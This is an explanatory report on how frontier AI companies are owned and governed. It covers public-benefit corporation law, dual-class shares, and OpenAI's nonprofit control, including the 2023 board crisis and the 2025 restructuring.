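# Ownership designs for frontier AI companies and their record in other industries

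## Owning an AI company: rights to money and rights to decide

Owning a company means holding rights over its money and rights over its decisions. In a small business the two usually go together. A baker who owns a bakery, for example, takes the profit and sets the opening hours. Large companies often split these rights, and frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, split them more than most. An investor may have a claim on billions of dollars of a developer's future profit but no say in what its models do, while a trustee who helps choose the board may have no claim on the profit.

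The distinction between rights to money and rights to decide matters because people want different things from AI ownership. Some want the public to share in the wealth that AI may produce. Others want somebody to have the power to hold back a dangerous system. An ownership design can share the wealth without giving anyone that power.

### What there is to own

A developer's most distinctive asset is its model weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until a model works. The weights are stored in a computer file, and anyone with the file and enough machines can run the model. Copying the file costs almost nothing, so owning the weights effectively means controlling who can access them.

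Computing capacity means chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. A developer can buy it or rent it. Google's parent, Alphabet, buys it, and the Miami Herald reported a capital spending forecast of $180 billion to $190 billion for 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rents it. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases in Anthropic's stock-market filing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Leases are only one kind of commitment, which may explain the gap. Anthropic rents some of its capacity from SpaceX, which owns a competing developer, xAI. That contract is for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

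Another asset is what the staff know, such as how to keep a huge training run from failing and which ideas did not work. Shareholders cannot own this knowledge, because employees can leave. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back four days later after an employee revolt and pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

Equity, the last kind of capital, is a claim on the company that holds or rents everything else. Shareholders own shares in the company, not the weights or chips themselves. The rights that come with a share depend on the company's charter, its founding rulebook.

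### Shares, boards and duties

Cash-flow rights are an owner's claim on profits, dividends and sale proceeds. Control rights are the power to choose directors, approve or block decisions, and change the company's rules. In the simplest company, every share carries the same amount of each. Many companies instead issue several classes of share, so that founders can sell most of the cash-flow rights and keep most of the votes. According to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class, against about 10% over the previous 45 years.

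Investors do not seem to have suffered from founder control. Ritter found that technology companies with two classes of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. This is weak evidence that founder control causes good returns, since the founders who can insist on it tend to run the companies that investors most want. Returns are also weak evidence of whether anyone restrained the founders.

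A vote can be worth very little to an outside shareholder. In 2026 Alphabet agreed to sell two kinds of stock to Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway. According to the Miami Herald, the price was $351.81 for a Class A share, which has one vote, and $348.20 for a Class C share, which has none, a difference of about 1%. Alphabet's founders hold roughly half the votes through a third class with ten votes a share, so a Class A buyer's votes will seldom decide anything.

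Shareholders elect a board of directors, which has legal authority over the business and appoints the chief executive, so shareholders rarely run the company themselves. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which legally requires them to act for those they serve rather than for themselves. In an ordinary American corporation, they serve the company and its shareholders, though courts give honest directors wide latitude over business decisions such as when to launch a product. A public-benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose.

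The leading American developers use both forms:

- Anthropic is a Delaware PBC, as the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows. It went public in November 2026, selling 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026), or about $93.5 billion of stock. A trust elects most of the board, and a single share in the founders' hands carries 50.1% of most other votes.
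- OpenAI Group is also a PBC. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all its directors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the equity when the present structure took effect in October 2025. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and staff and other investors held the remaining 47%. The company has since filed confidential papers for a share sale without settling on a date, as Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported.
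- Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation.
- xAI has belonged to SpaceX, a Texas corporation, since 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class B shares that carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. Elon Musk had 85.1% of the votes when the company filed to go public, Axios reported. California's public pension fund and two New York officials had already objected to the plan, under which, by the figures in Fortune (2026), Musk would have 79% of the control with 42% of the equity.

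Meta, the owner of Facebook, is likewise an ordinary corporation, and high-vote shares keep its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, in charge.

### A worked example

Northmere is a hypothetical AI developer. An investor, Orrin Capital, holds non-voting shares that carry 90% of the profits, and employees hold non-voting shares that carry the other 10%. A trust holds one special share, which is a share with defined votes or vetoes out of proportion to its economic value. This share gives the trust no profits but lets it elect all five directors.

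Northmere earns $10 billion and the board pays it all out. Orrin receives $9 billion, the employees receive $1 billion, and the trust receives nothing. The next year, Northmere has a new model ready that would add $4 billion to profits, but testers find that it gives real help to people who want to attack power grids, and the directors hold it back. Their decision costs Orrin $3.6 billion and the employees $400 million. Orrin cannot vote the directors out. It can sell its shares, or sue if it has grounds to argue that the directors breached a duty or a contract. It can also refuse to put in more money, which the directors will have to take seriously if Northmere needs $20 billion for chips in the spring.

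Suppose Orrin gives its entire stake to a fund that pays every citizen an equal dividend. Ninety per cent of the profits now go to different people, but control over the next release decision hasn't changed. Suppose instead that Orrin keeps its stake and the trust passes its one share to somebody who wants to release every model immediately. The company may behave quite differently within a week, even though nobody's dividend rights have changed.

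The special share would give a reckless trust the same power as a careful one. If Orrin were the one worried about power grids, it would have no vote to stop the release.

Northmere has a real parallel in Anthropic. Amazon and Google hold a class of its stock with full economic rights and, as Lichtenberg explains, no votes except where the law requires them.

### Why economists think ownership matters

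Ownership of a company settles who gets paid and who makes the decisions that contracts and laws leave open. The modern economic theory of ownership starts from the fact that no contract can cover everything. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, defined the owner of an asset as the party with residual control, meaning the right to decide every use of it that no contract has settled. That party has the stronger bargaining position when an unforeseen question comes up, and people who expect to have that position invest more beforehand. Grossman and Hart's example was insurance, where some agents own their client lists and others use lists owned by the insurer. They argued that the agent should own the list when renewals depend heavily on the agent's effort, because an agent without it could lose the reward for that effort.

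Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, described the core of ownership as the power to exclude others from using an asset. A researcher whose skills are worth most when combined with a certain cluster of chips has reason to heed whoever can deny access to it. Two of their results bear on AI: assets that are useless apart should have one owner, and a person who is indispensable to an asset should own it. Frontier AI fits the first result badly. Weights are worth little without computers to run them, yet Anthropic runs its weights partly on machines owned by SpaceX, a competitor. The lease protects Anthropic while it lasts, but SpaceX decides what happens to the machines afterward and in any situation the terms don't cover.

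Contracts can also reduce an owner's control, since an owner who wants to restrict a model is limited by any rights the company has already sold. Microsoft does not appoint OpenAI's directors, but its 2025 deal gave it access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, according to *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025).

Maskin and Tirole (1999) challenged the theory in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, showing that parties who can foresee their possible gains and losses can often write contracts that do as well as complete ones, even without foreseeing the physical details. This objection is serious where the stakes are predictable, but weaker for AI, because developers cannot predict with much confidence what their next model will be able to do, let alone what that will be worth or whom it might hurt.

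Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, used residual control to ask when a public service should have a private owner. In their model, a manager runs a facility, such as a prison, under a contract that fixes a basic service and a price. The manager can also look for ways to cut costs, which harm quality, and ways to raise quality, neither of which the contract can specify. A private owner can cut costs without approval and keeps the whole saving, but must negotiate a higher price with the government to profit from a quality improvement, and gets half its value. A public employee needs approval for either change and gets a smaller share of the gain, because the government can carry out part of the idea without them.

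To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a cost cut saves $10 million, takes $4 million worth of the manager's effort and does $8 million of damage to quality. The cut would leave society $2 million worse off, but a private owner would make it anyway and gain $6 million. A public employee could share only in the $2 million by which the saving exceeds the damage, so the effort would not be worthwhile. Now suppose a quality improvement is worth $10 million and takes the same effort. The private owner would get $5 million for it and go ahead. If the government could capture half the improvement without the public employee, that employee's share would be $2.5 million, which is too little to justify $4 million of effort.

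Public ownership therefore looks best where cost-cutting does serious harm that no contract can rule out and where innovation matters little. Hart and colleagues thought prisons came close to this case, since a contractor can save money by hiring cheaper, less well-trained guards. Safety testing of AI models is somewhat similar, because a customer or regulator can demand tests but can hardly specify how hard the testers must look. But inventing better safety methods is a quality improvement, and the private owner did better at those, provided somebody will pay for them. Hart and colleagues' basic model also assumes that the government wants what its citizens want.

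Hansmann (1996), in *The Ownership of Enterprise*, asked who should own a firm: its investors, workers, suppliers or customers. Each group bears some cost from dealing with a firm it does not own, such as being overcharged by a monopoly. Each would also bear costs as owner, from supervising managers, carrying risk and reaching decisions together. The best arrangement minimizes the total of these costs. Hansmann argues that investors so often end up as owners partly because they mostly want the same thing, which makes it easier for them to reach decisions. Farmers who sell the same crop can run a cooperative for a similar reason. Where customers cannot judge what they are getting, it may be best for nobody to have a claim on the profits, which is how Hansmann explains many nonprofits.

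This is a good guide to who can run a company efficiently but a poor guide to AI risk, because Hansmann's total covers only people who deal with the firm. It leaves out the harm to a person who never bought anything from a developer but suffers from an attack that its model made possible.

### What counts as constraining use

A developer constrains the use of its AI when it gives up money or speed because of possible harm to others. It can do this by holding back a release, refusing a customer or a use, slowing training, or paying for safety work it could have skipped. Shelving a model because nobody would buy it does not count as a constraint.

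Owners can share a company's proceeds, even generously, without sharing control of it. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which could do a great deal of good, but Lichtenberg notes that their special share would let them keep a say over the controlling vote even after giving away 98%.

### Five questions about any design

Where control lies in a given company is often hard to see from its legal form. Five questions bring most of it out.

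1. Who chooses the directors? Removing them matters as much as appointing them. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the nonprofit board has the sole right to hire the company's directors but shares the right to fire them. And somebody chooses the choosers: Anthropic's founders helped to select the first trustees of the trust that elects most of its board.

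2. Who can stop a release or a use? Electing a board is a slow instrument, and a launch can take a day. A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit has explicit authority to halt a release, Stokel-Walker reports, although the ordinary decision falls to the chief executive. Anthropic's prospectus leaves the matter less clear; the legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board.

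3. Who can change the rules? A veto is only as durable as the procedure for abolishing it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm with limited returns for investors in 2019, a history that Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, sets out; the PBC followed in 2025. At Anthropic, on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

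4. Who can enforce the rules in court? A duty that nobody can sue over is close to a promise. Anthropic itself has written that the PBC form allows directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them directly accountable to anyone other than stockholders. With a charity the enforcer is usually a state attorney general, who has many other things to do.

5. Does the overseer have its own information and money? Trustees who learn about a model only from the managers they oversee will find it hard to disagree with them. Money can bind just as tightly. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, so a decision to hold back a model that took a tenth off the company's value would have cost the Foundation $13 billion.

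## Public-benefit corporations: a duty to balance profit and purpose

A public-benefit corporation (PBC) has the same kinds of shares, votes and board as an ordinary company. The main difference is that its directors have a duty to balance profit and purpose. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, created the form in 2013. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs whose shares trade publicly or soon will.

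### The ordinary rule: eBay v. Newmark

Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, charged nothing for most listings. In 2004 eBay bought 28.4% of the company, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's summary of the case, *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster owned the rest. When eBay started a competing site, the two men used their control of the board to adopt a rights plan, a defence that dilutes any shareholder whose stake passes a set limit. In practice, the plan stopped eBay from selling its whole stake to one buyer. Newmark and Buckmaster argued that they were protecting craigslist's public-service culture from whoever might take over after their deaths.

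Chancellor William Chandler struck the plan down in 2010. He accepted that the two men sincerely did not want to maximize profit. But he ruled that because they had chosen a for-profit corporation and taken eBay's money, they had to at least promote the company's value for its shareholders.

The ruling is narrower than its reputation suggests, because Chandler was reviewing a takeover defence, which directors have to justify. He noted that in everyday matters, judges do not question a rational belief that higher wages or a gift to charity will eventually benefit shareholders. An ordinary board that wants to hold back a dangerous model can therefore usually do so by citing the risk of lawsuits, lost customers or a damaged reputation. Its legal position is weaker if it admits that the decision will leave shareholders poorer overall.

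### The Delaware statute, step by step

The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's charter to name at least one specific public benefit. Almost any good effect on people other than shareholders qualifies, whether artistic, medical, religious or technological, and so does reducing a bad effect. The board must balance that benefit with the shareholders' financial interests and the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects. The statute does not rank these three or limit how much of one a board may give up for another.

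Directors could hardly work under such an open-ended duty if every decision might lead to a lawsuit, so the statute protects them. When a decision involves the balance, directors satisfy their duties to the company and its shareholders if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and do not make a choice that no person of sound judgment would approve. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes this as a statutory version of the business judgment rule, the doctrine under which Delaware courts defer to honest business decisions. Owning the company's stock does not in itself create a conflict over the balance, so a director with $50 million of shares can vote on whether to launch a product.

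A plaintiff who proves that directors failed to balance profit and purpose might win a court order but no money from the directors. Unless the charter provides otherwise, the statute does not treat such a failure as bad faith or disloyalty when the director had no conflict of interest. Delaware companies can exempt their directors from paying damages for most other breaches, and they commonly do.

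The people a PBC is meant to benefit cannot sue over how its directors balance profit and purpose. Under the statute, the PBC provisions give directors no duty to anyone based on that person's interest in the public benefit or the company's effect on them. Even if a developer's charter names protection from dangerous AI as its purpose, a member of the public cannot sue the directors for neglecting it. Someone injured by a model may have an ordinary claim for damages, but that is true of any type of company.

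Only shareholders with enough stock can sue to enforce this duty. Together, the plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the minimum is either 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less. In an ordinary corporation, the law sets no minimum holding for shareholders who sue on the company's behalf, according to an H2O casebook.

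The threshold is very high for a large private company. OpenAI Group was worth about $500 billion in October 2025, judging by the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake, so a 2% holding would have cost $10 billion. The threshold is much lower for a listed company. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, about 24,100 shares, worth about $2 million, are enough. A safety charity could plausibly buy that many and sue, but it would have to overcome the directors' protection, and Delaware's usual rule for suits on a company's behalf would require it to have owned shares when the board made the disputed decision.

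At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement of the board's objectives for the public benefit and for the people the company affects, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts under those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The board picks the objectives and standards, and the company assesses its own success. The statute doesn't require it to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, though a company can add either requirement to its charter or bylaws.

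### Getting in and getting out

At first, Delaware made it hard for an existing company to become a PBC. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a conversion in 2013 needed approval from 90% of every class of stock, including non-voting stock. Shareholders who had not voted for it could also seek appraisal, in which a court sets a fair value for their shares and the company must buy them out. In 2015 the legislature cut the required vote to two-thirds of the voting stock and removed appraisal for listed companies.

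The older Delaware statute, preserved in Justia's *2019 Delaware Code* (2019), also made it difficult for a PBC to give up its public benefit. Deleting or even amending the benefit required the approval of two-thirds of the outstanding voting stock, so a mission-minded group with slightly more than a third of the votes could block the change. This was a modest mission lock, meaning a legal device that makes a company's stated purpose hard to change or abandon.

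Skadden's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) explains that the 2020 amendments lowered the vote needed to become a public-benefit corporation, or to stop being one, from two-thirds to a majority of outstanding shares. They also ended the special appraisal right, which had frequently deterred companies from converting, according to Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* (2020). Under Delaware's general rules, the board must propose a charter amendment before shareholders vote on it. A company can still set a higher voting threshold in its charter.

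### The first court test

A Delaware court first ruled on the duties of PBC directors on July 29, 2026, in Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park, thirteen years after the state authorized PBCs (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, 2026).

The company, MPower Financing, lends to international students. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. In early 2025 MPower was close to breaking a loan condition that required it to hold $17 million in cash. Two existing lenders offered a rescue loan that would let them convert their debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in the last funding round, in 2021. Conversion would raise the lenders' stake from about 25% to about 85%. A committee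 of three independent directors approved the deal, and other shareholders sued, arguing mainly that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better one.

When control of an ordinary corporation is sold, the 1986 Revlon decision requires directors to seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this duty cannot apply to PBC directors because it contradicts their duty to balance. He did not decide whether courts should still review the balancing in such a sale for reasonableness, and he dismissed the suit under the statutory protection. To overcome that protection by challenging the directors' preparation, the shareholders had to allege that the committee had failed to inform itself about all three interests, but they had complained only about the financial one.

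The ruling gives PBC directors some extra freedom. For example, a developer that is running out of cash might have two offers, the higher one from a buyer who plans to disband the safety team. A PBC's board can lawfully choose the lower offer, whereas an ordinary board would be under heavy pressure to take the higher one.

The case is much weaker evidence that anyone will enforce the public purpose. Nobody in it accused MPower of neglecting students, and Cooley points out that the directors won because the plaintiffs never alleged a failure to balance profit and purpose. The win therefore doesn't show that the directors had balanced them. No Delaware court appears to have found that a PBC's directors gave its purpose too little weight. That may not change soon, because only shareholders can bring such a claim and they rarely gain from winning it.

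### How companies have used the form

Wilson Sonsini found that no listed Delaware company had converted to a PBC by July 2020, although Laureate Education, which runs universities, had gone public as one in 2017. In February 2021, Veeva Systems, which makes software for drug companies, became the first to convert, after its shareholders overwhelmingly approved the change. Its stated purposes are to make the industries it serves more productive and to create high-quality jobs. A successful software company would probably do both anyway, so Veeva's experience shows that public investors will accept the form, but it is little evidence of whether they would accept lower profits for a public purpose.

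Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, was a certified "B Corp" but never a PBC, though it is a common example of a company that gave up its mission. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026) defines a benefit corporation as a type of company under state law, and a B Corp as a company of any type that has met the social and environmental standards of B Lab, a private nonprofit. B Lab also required certified companies to become benefit corporations within a set time. In 2017 investors attacked Etsy's spending, the board replaced the chief executive, and the company cut staff. Late that year Etsy let its certification lapse instead of converting, which would have required the votes of two-thirds of its stock. PBC status might not have saved the old management, because the same shareholders would have elected the board.

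There is little evidence on how benefit corporations behave in general. Murray (2015), in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, found that fewer than a tenth of the benefit corporations studied were publishing the reports that state law required. The form was new then, and many of the companies were tiny. A similar check would be difficult in Delaware, where PBCs can give their statements to shareholders without publishing them.

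Benefit corporations are hard even to count. The Grunin Center confirmed close to 7,000 from public data in 13 jurisdictions. More than 3,000 of them were in Colorado, but only about 1,000 of those were in good standing in April 2026. The Center could find no comprehensive public list for Delaware, which is probably one of the main jurisdictions. Without one, nobody can draw a proper sample of Delaware PBCs and compare their conduct with that of similar ordinary companies.

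### xAI adopts the form and drops it

Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, with the stated aim of having a material positive impact on society and the environment. Nevada's disclosure rules were stricter than Delaware's. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* describes a yearly outside assessment of the company's impact and a published report.

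xAI kept its public-benefit status for about a year. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, drawing on CNBC's reporting and state records, dates the end of that status to May 2024. Musk was then in a lawsuit with OpenAI, and the change was not widely known until the following year.

xAI has since lost its independence too. By July 2026, five months after its merger with SpaceX, it had a new name, SpaceXAI, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. SpaceX itself went public in June, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Musk's share of its votes at about 84%. In October Musk said that SpaceX and Tesla were exploring a merger, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk signals Tesla and SpaceX could merge* (2026). Parekh estimates that Musk could hold about 74% of the votes in the combined company if SpaceX's high-vote shares carry over. If either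 company adopted a public benefit tomorrow, Musk would have enough votes to approve its removal, even under a two-thirds rule.

### A case where both choices are lawful

Suppose Northmere, the hypothetical developer whose profitable new model could help people attack power grids, is a Delaware PBC and its charter names safe AI development as its public benefit. Engineers think six more months of work would remove most of the danger, at a cost of $2 billion in lost profit. The five directors have no private interest in the outcome. They spend two days questioning the testers and the finance staff.

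The directors vote to wait, and write in the minutes that an attack could cut off power to hospitals. Orrin Capital, the investor entitled to 90% of the profits, loses $1.8 billion. Orrin can sue because it owns far more than 2% of the shares, but it will almost certainly lose the case. The directors were informed and disinterested, and plenty of sensible people would have made the same decision.

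Now suppose the directors vote to launch. They write that the model will speed up medical research, that filters will stop most harmful requests, and that a less careful competitor is two months behind. This decision is lawful too, for the same reasons. Households that depend on the grid cannot challenge how the directors balanced these interests. The trust that elects Northmere's board cannot either, because its single share is far below 2% of the total. The trust can replace the directors, but that power comes from its special share, and the trust would have the same power in an ordinary corporation.

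A plaintiff would have a better case if the directors had never looked at the test results, or if most of them had a side deal with a customer waiting for the model, because either fact could take away the directors' protection. Without such deals, directors who read the results in full are protected even if they then launch the model.

The freedom to wait still has some value. Directors who think a launch is wrong can say so, rather than having to argue that it would damage the brand, and a chief executive cannot tell them that the law requires the most profitable choice. This adds little for a six-month delay, which an ordinary board could probably defend too. It adds more when the sacrifice is large and permanent, or when the company is up for sale. But it helps only directors who already want to hold back, and the corporate form does nothing to put such people on the board. A charter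 can require more than the statute does, as OpenAI's does with an extra duty on safety.

### The five questions

1. Who chooses the directors? Whoever would choose them in an ordinary corporation, normally the shareholders. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit get their power over the board from other arrangements.

2. Who can stop a release or a use? The board can, or managers acting under it. The statute gives no outsider a veto, and it does not require the board to review a release at all.

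3. Who can change the rules? The board and a majority of the outstanding voting stock can remove the public benefit or rewrite it, unless the charter sets a higher bar. A founder with most of the votes can supply that majority alone.

4. Who can enforce the rules in court? Shareholders who meet the ownership threshold. The only shareholders likely to sue for more restraint are those who care about something besides their returns, and the statute protects careful directors against them as well.

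5. Does the overseer have its own information and money? The PBC form creates no separate overseer. Shareholders receive the company's own statement every two years and can use Delaware's general right to demand corporate records, which the plaintiffs in the MPower case had failed to do before suing. They pay for any investigation themselves, at least at the start.

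## Nonprofit control: OpenAI from 2015 to 2026

A PBC lets its directors hold the company back for the public's sake, but shareholders normally choose those directors. Under nonprofit control, a charity appoints the company's board, regardless of the charity's share of the profits, and its own directors must serve its charitable purpose. OpenAI has had some version of this arrangement since 2019, which makes it the main test of the design among frontier developers.

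### How a charity controls a business

A charity has no shareholders, and nobody may take its surplus as profit. Its board usually chooses its own successors. But a charity can hold shares in a business, use the votes to pick the business's directors, and spend the dividends on its purpose.

A nonprofit can control a company while holding little of its equity. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and moved its commercial work into a subsidiary in 2019. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary's management but held about 2% of its equity, according to 2023 press reports cited in Not For Private Gain. The nonprofit was also entitled to all profits above a cap on investors' returns.

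The nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit's directors could put the mission first in every decision, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have to weigh a mission against investors' returns.

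A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors. In the United States that job falls mainly to state attorneys general, who can investigate a charity, sue directors who misuse its assets, and ask a court to block a deal. They have often used these powers when nonprofit hospitals and health insurers became for-profit companies. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets under a statute that also covers out-of-state charities that do business in California. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation headquartered in California, so both states have authority over it. Delaware's elected attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

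### The board fires Sam Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Two of them, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also ran the company. The other four dismissed Altman on November 17, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had clear authority to do it, and no investor had a vote, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion.

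The directors had no way to keep the company running after they dismissed Altman. Brockman resigned the same day. Within three days Microsoft had offered to hire both men and build a new AI laboratory around them, with jobs for any colleagues who followed. The offer was credible because Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computers and had a licence to much of its technology. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Besides their loyalty, they had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of employee shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

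The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate. According to Stokel-Walker, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

The episode is strong evidence that a valid legal power can fail when the staff can take their work elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about whether a nonprofit can stop a dangerous release, because the directors were not trying to stop one and gave the staff almost no explanation. A board that held back a single model and published alarming test results might keep the support of more of its employees.

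### The bargain of October 2025

A year later, in December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would pursue projects in health care, education and science. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, OpenAI argued that it needed a more conventional structure to raise capital and that a successful company would leave the nonprofit well funded.

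Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review that October. Her office hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis. Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change its plan, and in May 2025 it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The recapitalization, in which holders exchanged their old claims for shares in a new PBC, closed on October 28, 2025.

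Both states agreed not to object to the deal in return for commitments, but neither endorsed it. The most detailed list of commitments is in the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). The table draws on a comparison by Not For Private Gain, which called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original plan.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
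|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's control | Management of the whole business | A minority shareholder's votes | Appointment of directors and approval of safety decisions |
| Mission ahead of profit | In all decisions | In none | In safety and security decisions |
| Charity's financial claim | About 2% of equity and all profits above the cap | Reportedly about $30 billion of equity | 26% of equity, worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares |
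| AGI | Reserved for the charity to govern | No provision | No separate right |

### What the Class N shares do

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds two kinds of stock in the new company, OpenAI Group. Its ordinary common stock gave it about 26% of the equity. Its Class N stock gives it control. As long as the Foundation holds Class N, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

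- change its mission or its governance guidelines
- sell itself or its material assets
- issue more Class N stock, or, with an exception for some Class B stock, other shares that vote on directors
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that harms the Class N holder in particular.

Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock, so the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still choose the company's board. Bracy (2026) argues in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that this will surprise many investors. Bracy writes for EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organizations.

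Selling the stake would still weaken the Foundation's hold. According to Not For Private Gain, shareholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted a 26% stake against removal, the other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining votes. If it had sold that stake, they would need only two-thirds. The Foundation could choose who filled the empty seats, but its appointees would know that investors could remove them.

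Class N stock can also protect managers. In February 2025, while Elon Musk was trying to buy control of OpenAI, the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit. The Financial Times suggested that OpenAI may have wanted them to fend off such a bid. If the Foundation's directors side with management, their power over appointments mainly shields managers from large investors such as Microsoft.

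### Putting the mission first on safety

OpenAI's charter departs from the usual PBC balancing duty on safety and security issues. When deciding these issues, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, according to the memorandum with the California Attorney General.

A director of an ordinary PBC is allowed to vote to launch a risky model because a rival is about to take the company's customers. An OpenAI director can't vote for that reason, but could still argue that OpenAI should launch for the mission's sake, because a less careful rival would harm humanity if it pulled ahead. The rule therefore restricts the reasons directors can give more than the decisions they can reach.

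It also depends on what counts as a safety issue. Bracy points out that the company's charter doesn't define this. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, warned that OpenAI might treat pricing, partnerships, launch dates and the allocation of computing power as ordinary business. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not expressly covering lobbying.

The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board has the most direct power to restrain OpenAI. The California Attorney General required a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

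A group of OpenAI staff, the Safety Advisory Group, first assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone designated in his place, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision, but the memorandum does not make clear whether the committee must vote to approve every model. A September 2024 board resolution sets out the committee's powers more fully, but OpenAI had not published it when Not For Private Gain reviewed the deal.

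If management defied the committee, the Foundation could go to court over the contract. It could also replace the company's directors, who could then dismiss Altman, but that takes time. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who disliked most of the deal, wanted the Foundation to be able to hire and fire the chief executive directly (Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*). Still, he thought the control provisions were about as good as anyone could hope for once OpenAI had decided to become a PBC. He wrote that they would matter more than the Foundation's share of the profits if they held up and the Foundation used them wisely.

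The company must also publish the OpenAI Charter, an older statement of principles, as its guide to carrying out the mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but noted that the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

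### What the states can still do

The memorandum gives California a continuing role. Members of one of the Foundation's board committees must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff must be available every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review any of these changes, and the Foundation must pay their reasonable costs.

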